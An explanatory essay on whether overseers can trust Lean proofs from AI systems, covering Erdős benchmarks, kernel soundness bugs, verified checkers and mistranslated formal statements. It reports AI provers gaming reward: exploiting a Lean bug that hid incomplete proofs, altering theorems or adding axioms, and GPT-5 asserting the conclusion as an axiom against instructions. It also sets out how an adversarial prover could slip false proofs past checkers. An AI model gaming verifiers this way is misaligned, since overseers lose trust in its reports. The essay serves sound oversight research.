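*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses formal proofs for a benchmark of unsolved problems because of that range. Such problems have no answer key, so two earlier benchmarks asked for objects that a program could check, such as a graph or a formula. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that this excludes most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. They also found the checking unreliable. Some of the programs accept a close numerical match, which is evidence but not proof, and the organisers of one benchmark had to remove two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. The same organisers estimate that 10–40% of their problems are impossible because the requested object doesn't exist.

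Even a disproof can require a general argument. One problem dating from 1931 in the new benchmark is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) work, and their largest is half of 2ⁿ. Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A single set can't refute this, because the conjecture could still hold with a smaller fraction. A disproof has to show that for every fraction, some suitable set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra eventually did.

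The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or took an interest in, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty, and considered each worth a paper in a high-level journal. The AI system receives each conjecture in Lean and must prove it or its negation, so the benchmark can include false conjectures. A few might be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms. The system gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access. Comparator checks its submission in a separate environment.

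In the first round, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, one by proof and one by disproof, for $218 and $247. Two older OpenAI models and two Claude models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, including the 1931 problem, and all attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that 17 of the 68 had been settled by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that accompanied OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October.

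These results are more trustworthy than most claims about AI and mathematics, but a low score is hard to interpret. A model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Mathlib lacks a standard result that the argument needs, so Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The format also excludes problems that can't be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. The earlier experiment in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) had a different weakness, because its Erdős problems were whichever ones volunteers had already formalised. The paper reported that its system resolved 9 of 353 problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the nine as unambiguously resolved.

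### Proof as a social process

The best-known objection to machine-checked proof is about whether anyone should believe the result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, start from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone with a new proof tells colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If the proof survives, other people restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it and connect it with other subjects. Confidence grows as they do this, and when a proof is wrong, other mathematicians find the mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group began to reconsider only after a third group independently obtained the American result.

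De Millo and colleagues then argue that formal proofs about programs can't go through this process. These proofs are long and dull, and nobody wants to read one or tell a friend about it, so people must believe them blindly or not at all. An automatic checker wouldn't help, in their view, because there would be no real-world basis for trusting its verdict. They also argue that because the requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, somebody has to make an informal step from one to the other.

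The replies began within months, in letters published together as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election". In a later comment on this *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport credits De Millo and colleagues with some excellent observations but complains that they considered only the most naive form of verification. W. D. Maurer compared a verifier to a compiler, which translates a program into machine code. Nobody reads the machine code, because people have learned to trust the compiler. Maurer also accepted that the step from what users want to a specification is informal. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes what the users want.

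Thirty years later, Asperti and colleagues argued that a proof serves both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A machine can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. They also pointed out that some theorems with short statements have only very long proofs. If people accepted only proofs they could read comfortably, they would have to give up those theorems. Their argument seems right, and the quarrel over the two contradictory results supports it. Under the social process, it took a third proof to suggest which result was wrong, whereas a formal check would have exposed the gap in the faulty argument, provided someone could formalise it.

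The objection is still partly right about where trust comes from. People trust Lean's kernel partly because many others have read it, tried to break it and written rival checkers. That is a social process too, but people apply it to one short program, whereas De Millo and colleagues assumed that each long proof would need its own readers.

Similar complaints continue in the age of AI. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which cites De Millo and colleagues, calls automated proof-solving "the Same Old Dead End" in its subtitle. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is more sympathetic to machines. It concludes that De Millo and colleagues were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end. Mathematicians now trust the kernel's verdict and argue instead about whether the formal statement is the right one.

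No checker can take over that last job completely, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why. A program can compare only formal things, so before it can confirm that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q, somebody must write Q in formal terms, as S′. Checking that S′ expresses Q then raises the same problem. At some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge what it means. For the Erdős benchmark, Bloom read the 18 statements that software had translated into Lean and compared each with the original problem.

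## How false proofs have been accepted

In 2026, some people trying to break Lean's kernel succeeded, often with help from an AI model. Their successes and older faults in the software around the kernel test the first three premises: that the checker checked the right file, that the checker is correct, and that the logic and axioms are sound.

### Faults outside the kernel

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from 2025, was trained partly by rewarding it for Lean proofs that Lean accepted. It could use `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. If the search doesn't finish the proof, the tactic fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress this warning, so the file compiled without it even though the kernel had never approved a complete proof. In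 *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace at least three of the model's claimed successes to this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, which are benchmarks made up largely of competition problems.

Vamshi and Yang (2026) write in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that DeepSeek's own researchers had reported the exploit. Vamshi and Yang then audited a small version of the model on PutnamBench, using a Lean release that still had the bug. Scanning the proofs for the word `sorry` found nothing wrong, but some of them depended on the axiom `sorryAx`. They had to throw out 4 accepted proofs with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128 attempts. When a tree search guided the attempts, they threw out 11 and 19, though they don't claim that the search caused the difference.

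The first premise failed because the people scoring the proofs had treated the absence of an error message as the kernel's verdict. The kernel itself made no mistake. Newer versions of Lean don't have this bug, and anyone using an old one can still catch such proofs by printing their axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to establish such a general claim, but developers have good reason to plan for such behavior.

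The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes training a 560-billion-parameter model that could earn rewards without proving the theorem. A file could compile even if the model had altered the theorem, changed its conditions or added its own axioms. The team therefore wrote a program that turns the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which show the grammatical structure of the code, and rejects the submission if the two don't match. This catches crude substitutions, but not a file that redefines its notation, which comparator would catch.

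In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, how native evaluation can let a false axiom into a Lean proof. The company wrote a tiny fake proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's editor marked the fake with the same blue ticks it gives valid proofs, although Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the theorem runs to 13 million lines.

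The fault was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For one extreme kind of input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while the fast compiled version returned the whole original. Ordinary evaluation and native evaluation could therefore prove contradictory results, from which any statement can be proved. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. An overseer who printed the theorem's axioms would have seen a fourth entry, after the three standard ones, that named native evaluation.

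### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug in the kernel is more serious, because the list of axioms may look normal. Such bugs used to be rare. Carneiro notes that nobody reported one in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. But as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and several proof assistants had a short spike of soundness bugs. A report in March described seven errors in Rocq's kernel that were found with Claude's help.

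In July, Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's kernel was missing a check on variables. A term makes no sense if it uses a variable that nothing introduces, as `h.2` would without the `fun h =>` in front of it. The kernel rejected such terms in definitions and theorems but accepted them in `opaque` declarations, which are less common. A malicious program could use this to get a proof of `False` accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on 22 July, the bug did not affect people who used comparator.

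On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

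The fault was in how the kernel handles nested type definitions, where the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel rewrites nested definitions into a simpler form before checking them. If the containing type took an input that its members never used, the rewriting dropped that input before the kernel had type-checked it. Someone could therefore hide a badly typed term there and use it to prove `False`. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that Lean's theory does not have the same flaw.

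Lean's elaborator would have caught the bad term, so an attacker had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting the features that make this possible. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or tampering with memory. The kernel therefore has to catch every bad term by itself.

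Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, and they found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a fix for a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past comparator if it ran only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that a further release on 21 August closed more gaps in the checking of nested types. An overseer who had checked a proof in June using the recommended tool with only one kernel would have had good reason to check it again.

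### Running several checkers

The usual protection against a bug in one checker is to run several, and the Collatz file showed the limits of this. Nanoda, the main outside checker, checked the spot that the official kernel missed, but a week-old version of it also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. That version did not verify the name of an object's type when a term extracted part of the object, as `h.2` does with a pair. The false proof put a term that the old nanoda would accept in a place that the official kernel did not check.

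Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. The current version of nanoda rejected the file, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

A second checker helps much more against accidents than against an adversary. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the flawed proofs that honest people submit, and that their errors are independent. About one flawed proof in a million will then get past both. If people submit 10,000 flawed proofs, one checker will accept about ten, while the pair will probably accept none. A third independent checker with the same error rate lowers the combined rate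 to one in a billion.

A dishonest prover can choose which flawed proof to submit. If it knows a bug in each of two checkers and can exploit both in one file, that file passes both every time, however rare such files are. The overseer therefore needs to know how likely it is that both checkers contain a bug the prover can find. If each checker has a one in ten chance of containing such a bug, and the bugs are independent and easy to combine, the prover has a one in 100 chance of getting a false proof past both, which is 10,000 times the rate for honest mistakes. A third such checker would reduce the chance to one in 1,000, still far above the one in a billion for honest mistakes.

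Lean's checkers are public, so the prover can also test files privately and submit only one that passes. Even if it picked flawed files at random and only one in a million passed, three million attempts would give it about a 95% chance of finding one that did. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it rewards any proof that passes the check, even a flawed one.

It is also doubtful that the checkers are independent. Lean4lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its code for these types is a translation of the official code. Some of the checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena are also closely related. The one in Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, for instance, is a modified copy of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. It rejected all 49 invalid proofs in the version of the test it was run on. That is reassuring about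 tricks already in the test, which now include the Collatz one, but it is little evidence about new ones.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

If someone can prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem, there is no need to find its bugs one by one. In July 2026 Breitner wanted such a checker soon and first tried a more modest one that justified each verdict as it went. When it decided that a term had a certain type, it also had to prove, in a small separate system for set theory, that the set representing the term belonged to the set representing the type. This made it a certifying algorithm that produced a new witness for every step. It worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical.

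Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a proof that no file it accepts can contain a proof of `False`. The proof shows that every accepted file can be translated into sets, in a way similar to the translation in Carneiro's thesis. This proof would have failed if con-leche had been missing a check like the one behind the Collatz bug, because an unchecked term might not belong to the right set.

Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

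The proof supports the third premise as well as the second. Carneiro's 2019 consistency proof covered Lean 3, which left some doubt about Lean 4's additions. Everything con-leche accepts can be translated into sets, so a flaw in those additions can't produce a contradiction that con-leche would accept. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) give this as a reason not to worry that a proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic.

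The guarantee still assumes that the set theory used for the translation is consistent. It also applies to con-leche as written in Lean, but the computer runs machine code that Lean's compiler produced from it, and this code relies on other software, such as a library for very large numbers. A bug in the compiler or the other software could make the running program behave differently from the one in the proof.

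Con-ron is meant to catch such bugs. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, which has its own compiler. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to show that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. If both programs accept a false proof, either the shared argument is wrong or two unrelated pieces of software have failed in matching ways, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

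Lean4lean would be a third verified checker. Its proof was still missing the part about types like family trees when the Collatz bug appeared, and de Moura thinks finishing this part would have exposed the bug. In October 2026, de Moura expected the whole proof within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory behind it, but nobody had published the result. Lean4lean follows the official kernel's code closely, so we would also learn more from its proof about the kernel most people use.

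The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, even though people wanted con-leche because they no longer fully trusted that kernel. One could also check the proof with nanoda, or prove nanoda correct, but some program would then have to check the proof about nanoda. Con-leche could check its own proof, but a faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness.

The arrangement is less circular than it looks. For an overseer to trust con-leche, the official kernel must have been right about only one file, which anyone can inspect and run through other checkers, whereas trusting the kernel directly requires it to be right about every file a prover might send. The first condition is much easier to meet. However, Claude wrote the file, which is a reason to be careful, since Lean's manual would class it as potentially malicious if nobody had reviewed it.

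More checking can't remove the assumption about set theory. Because of Gödel's theorem, any proof that Lean's rules are consistent must start from something that Lean can't prove. A stronger theory could justify that assumption, but then one would have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. At some point people have to accept a theory because it seems right and long use has turned up no contradiction. Mathematicians have used set theory for over a century, and most relied on it before they had heard of Lean. The large cardinals in Carneiro's version go beyond what most mathematicians use, but set theorists know them well.

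Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with the checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command can run them all inside a sandbox. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The amount of computation this takes may become a problem. De Moura points to one AI-era project with over 50 million lines of Lean, twenty times the size of Mathlib, and to proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. Exporting everything and rechecking it from scratch, as is done now, won't work at that size, so Lean's developers are working on ways to recheck only what has changed.

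### Whether proof assistants can withstand an adversary

By January 2026, several verification engineers were arguing that proof assistants are not robust to adversaries. The designers of these tools had mostly expected users who wanted a correct proof. ACL2, an older proof assistant, lets a user declare code trusted and then accepts the code's results, even 1 + 1 = 3. The public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, listed 83 reports of proofs of `False`, nine of them still open. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to look for such weaknesses, and an overseer who believes that formal proofs are always sound may not check for them.

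One reply at the time was that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort and that there was no fundamental obstacle to fixing them. On this view, Lean was clearly unsafe when building a file, because it ran untrusted code, but its kernel had no known holes. Holes were found in the kernel about six months later. The claim that Lean's weaknesses could be fixed has held up better. Lean's developers fixed the bugs quickly and had a verified checker in general release within three months of the Collatz report.

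Two Lean users who sign as Max and Thomas have since made a $256 bet, described in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine it need at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Max is unsure whether OpenAI's researchers went looking for all the bugs they reported or came across some because a model in training was already using them.

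Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks people will spot the cheating quickly. A proof that exploits a bug has to contain something unusual, and Lean offers many ways to look for it. For example, printing the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code and feeding it back to Lean makes the elaborator report an error. Reviewers can also work from the exported proof, which is plain data and can't run code on their machines. Thomas worries most about size, because a model can hide a small exploit in 100 million lines of otherwise normal code.

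The Collatz case supports Thomas's view so far. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat. But Kumar had found the bug and was using the disproof partly to publicise a company, so nobody was trying very hard to hide the cheat. A false proof of a less famous claim, in a much larger file, would be a better test.

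It is also unclear how often AI systems look for such bugs on their own. Breitner, who has worked closely on Lean's kernel bugs, wrote in December 2026 of not yet having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, only publicity stunts arranged to look that way. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did use the `apply?` bug without being asked to, but perhaps it never set out to find a bug. Its training rewarded proofs that happened to use this one, so it produced more of them, and an overseer would have received the same false proofs if the model had gone looking for the bug.

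## When the formal statement is not the intended claim

Even if every checker works perfectly, an accepted proof establishes only the statement in the file, which may differ from the one the overseer wanted. The fourth premise is needed because of this difference, called the specification gap. No kernel can detect the gap, because a kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement.

If the formal statement is stronger than the intended claim, a proof of the statement also proves the claim. If it is weaker, part of the claim remains unproved. If it is false although the claim is true, an honest prover will either fail or prove its negation, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

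### Common forms of the gap

Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, many of them open problems. Volunteers and AI tools translate the statements from ordinary mathematical English. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the collection holds 7,559 statements, and contributors have corrected 291 that didn't express the intended claim. In 140 of these, the translator had misrepresented the original, for instance with a wrong quantifier (the "for every" or "there exists" in a claim) or a missing condition. In another 103, the translator had overlooked how Lean defines a type or an operation. Only 16 errors came from the original text.

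| Form | Intended claim | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier | For every number there is a larger one | Some number is larger than every number |
| Wrong direction | If a number is divisible by 4, it is even | If a number is even, it is divisible by 4 |
| Missing condition | 997 different points have at least 1,991 midpoints between them | Any 997 points do, even if they coincide |
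| Contradictory hypotheses | A string's shortest repeating block has length N | No number below N, including 0, is the length of a repeating block |
| Definition with another meaning | Some pieces together cover a whole group | The pieces together generate the group |
| Lean convention | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 5 = 0 |

The missing condition comes from a competition problem in CombiBench, one of the five benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited. The problem's first Lean version allowed points to coincide. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was false.

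Contradictory hypotheses do more damage because they make everything provable. Another CombiBench problem is about an endless repeating string of a's and b's whose shortest repeating block has length N. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that shifting the string by fewer than N places always changes it. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a string by 0 changes nothing. No string meets this requirement, so anyone could prove the theorem in a few lines without using any facts about strings.

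The example about groups comes from Erdős problem 274, the question of whether a group can be divided into pieces of a certain kind that all have different sizes. An early Lean version used Mathlib's general definition of a partition. For subgroups, that definition requires only that combining members of the pieces can produce every member of the group, not that every member belongs to a piece.

An omitted condition isn't always a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of a textbook exercise about linear maps for omitting the book's condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But with the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, the result also holds in infinite dimensions. The Lean version is therefore stronger than the exercise, and a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

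### How a convention can reverse a theorem

Lean requires a function to return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs for which mathematicians would leave it undefined. Mathlib therefore sets both 1/0 and the square root of a negative real number to 0. Theorems about division then require the divisor to be nonzero, so the convention does no harm to people who remember it. In the natural numbers, subtraction stops at 0 and division rounds down, so 1 / 2 * 2 is 0 there but 1 in the rational numbers.

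This matters in a problem from FormalMATH, another of the audited benchmarks, which is to show that a set M is strictly contained in a set N. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, so its members are 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1.

The Lean version makes a and b natural numbers. Lean subtracts 4b from b² before it adds 5, so whenever 4b is larger than b², the subtraction gives 0 and the result is 5:

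| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value of b² − 4b + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Value in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

N has lost the numbers 1 and 2. The benchmark's statement is therefore false, and the opposite statement is a theorem:

`{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4*b + 5} ⊂ {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1}`

If b is at most 4, the value is 5, which is 2² + 1. If b is larger, the subtraction works as usual and the value is (b − 2)² + 1. So M contains everything in N, and it also contains 2, which is not in N. A correct kernel will accept this proof, which needs no unusual axioms. But someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will believe the reverse of the truth. Making the variables integers instead of natural numbers would have avoided the problem.

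### Hypotheses and axioms

Printing a theorem's axioms reveals unfinished proofs and false axioms, but it doesn't reveal what the theorem assumes. Yakov Pechersky gave a tiny example in Dean Young's *What lean can't do* (2022), a discussion among Lean users. In current Lean it looks like this:

`theorem foo (h : 1 = 2) : 3 = 4 := absurd h (by decide)`

The proof uses the false hypothesis `h` to reach a false conclusion, yet the list of axioms is empty.

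The reason is that the proof of `foo` is a function that takes a proof of 1 = 2 and returns a proof of 3 = 4. Nobody can supply that input, but the kernel only has to check what the function would return if somebody did. The list contains only the named axioms that the proof term refers to, so it leaves out the hypothesis, which is an input to the function. The theorem is also true, because its statement is only that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4.

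An overseer therefore has to look for hypotheses in the statement and in any definition it uses. Comparator rejects a proof if the prover has added a hypothesis to the overseer's statement. It can't detect a hypothesis that is already in the reference statement, which can happen if the prover wrote that statement or the overseer accepted it without reading it closely.

A formal proof may establish a result only under a hypothesis, as happened with the unit distance counterexample. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within about a week, the company Logical Intelligence used its own AI system to produce a 33,087-line Lean version. This version assumed a theorem of number theory whose proof takes over 100 pages and which nobody had formalised. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who examined the formalisation,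 explains in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that the company had formalised "precisely the statement that the profound theorem of number theory implied" the counterexample.

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) discloses the two textbook results that the proof assumes, down from about 30 at first, and reports that comparator found no hidden axioms. Both statements can be true because assumptions in an implication aren't axioms. But someone who read only the announcement's title and the comparator result might have thought Lean had checked the whole argument.

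When a proof assumes outside theorems, a specification gap can also arise in how those theorems are stated. After the system's first attempt, Buzzard found errors in its statements of the outside theorems, and the company had the system correct them. If a misstated version had been false, the implication would have established nothing about unit distances, just as `foo` establishes nothing about 3 and 4. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof with no such assumptions. OpenAI's Sol model had written it under Alexeev's direction, producing 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks.

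### A misstated Erdős problem

Erdős offered $1,000 for a solution to the conjecture that one can turn any finite Sidon set into a perfect difference set modulo some v by adding more numbers to it. The conjecture is now problem 707 on Bloom's website. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. A perfect difference set modulo v must also have differences that give every remainder from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. The set {1, 2, 5, 15, 17} is an example for v = 21.

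*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. While writing the paper, Alexeev and Mixon discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős first posed the question. They wondered whether Hall's argument had some flaw that everyone else knew about, so they had ChatGPT write Lean proofs of both counterexamples. The code was more than 6,000 lines long, and neither of them knew Lean.

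They didn't have to write the Lean statement because Google DeepMind's collection already contained one, but it allowed v to be 0. Working modulo 0 is the same as working with the ordinary integers, so the perfect difference set could be infinite, and every finite Sidon set extends to an infinite perfect difference set. The Lean statement was therefore true, although the real conjecture is false. Adding the condition `v ≠ 0` corrected the statement.

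Xu's *Erdos 707* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, shows how easily people assume that a published statement is right. Kim Morrison wrote that nobody needed to worry that the paper had proved the wrong theorem, because the statement came from DeepMind's collection. Thirteen minutes later, Andrew Yang quoted the paper's remark that this statement was wrong. Bhavik Mehta proved the v = 0 case in Lean the same day. A valid proof of the misstated conjecture was therefore well within reach, and anyone who trusted the theorem's name would have believed that Erdős was right.

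### Defects in benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors on a larger scale by running automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Most are only reasons to look again, such as a division where the program couldn't confirm that the divisor isn't zero. In 398 cases, Lean certified that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample or deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses. Half of the 398 were axioms in a single benchmark's files. Because the versions share many problems, neither total gives an error rate.

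*Formal Conjectures* gives a better estimate of how common errors are. A review of 100 statements from the collection, mostly of solved problems, found 14 that didn't match their sources, a count the paper treats as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than intended. The weaker ones matter most to an overseer, because a proof of one could pass for a proof of the real claim.

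Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. The provers' scores fell when the researchers used a version of the benchmark ProofNet in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

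### When the prover also writes the statement

A model that translates a question into Lean and then proves the resulting statement could make the proof easier by translating badly. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 logic problems in English, with three runs of each setting. The model had to write each problem's premises as Lean axioms and its conclusion as a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation, or report that it could do neither. No library constrained the translation, so the model had to choose every definition itself.

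The models mostly behaved well when they did everything in one pass. They reported "uncertain" in 27–43% of cases, and their true-or-false answers were right 94–98% of the time. Even when told which answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, they usually reported failure if that answer was wrong.

The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then was told to write the proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 cases. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases where the problem was faulty and analysed the other 105. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was common knowledge that the premises didn't include, in 13 it was invented, and in 12 it introduced a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms in runs that needed more attempts, so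 it may have done so as a last resort after failing to prove the theorem from the original ones.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms. Its errors came earlier, in the translation, where they are harder to detect. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals at an event's location wins the most at the event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and, when it couldn't prove the conclusion, added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its chain of thought had included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The model that Kim and colleagues used to classify errors did not detect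 the substitution.

An overseer can easily catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage. That comparison won't catch what DeepSeek-R1 did, because nothing changed between the stages. The 94–98% figure doesn't show that the translations were good either, since it measures right answers, and a right answer can rest on a bad translation. Both models are from 2025 and were tested on fairly simple problems, so newer ones may do better or be harder to catch. Either way, it is safer for an overseer to write the statement, or at least approve it before the prover starts, than to rely on the prover for both the statement and the proof.

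### Ways to test a statement

A short statement in familiar terms is the easiest to check. In July 2026 Buzzard received a 1,076-line AI-written file that was supposed to contain a counterexample to a question posed by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. After scanning it for harmful code, he took less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it claimed a counterexample existed, and that Lean accepted the proof. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, argues that such conjectures carry less risk because they don't rest on long chains of definitions.

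This relies on the library's definitions being right. In *What lean can't do*, Mario Carneiro notes that Lean can't stop anyone from defining the rational numbers and calling them the real numbers. He thinks Mathlib is very unlikely to contain anything totally mislabelled, because people curate it. New definitions haven't had that curation, and the DeepMind collection needs 251 files of definitions and supporting results that Mathlib lacks. A specification for a large program may need many more.

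One can test a new definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it. The DeepMind collection has 2,144 such test statements. Alexeev and Mixon proved, among other things, that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. This wouldn't have exposed the v = 0 error, because it is also true for v = 0. A test that every perfect difference set is finite would have failed, but one would have to suspect that the definition allowed infinite sets to think of it.

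Trying to prove the negation needs less foresight. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements in the DeepMind collection, and when they succeed, it is usually because the statement is faulty. A suspiciously easy proof of a famous open problem also suggests a faulty statement. One can also try to derive `False` from the hypotheses alone, which would have caught the CombiBench string problem. But these methods work only if the prover finds the proof. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false goals that the AI agent trying to prove them failed to catch in several rounds of review. The agent kept leaving a `sorry` and proposing more drastic rewrites of the proof, until a person found counterexamples. None of these methods would detect a statement that is true and hard to prove but differs from the intended claim.

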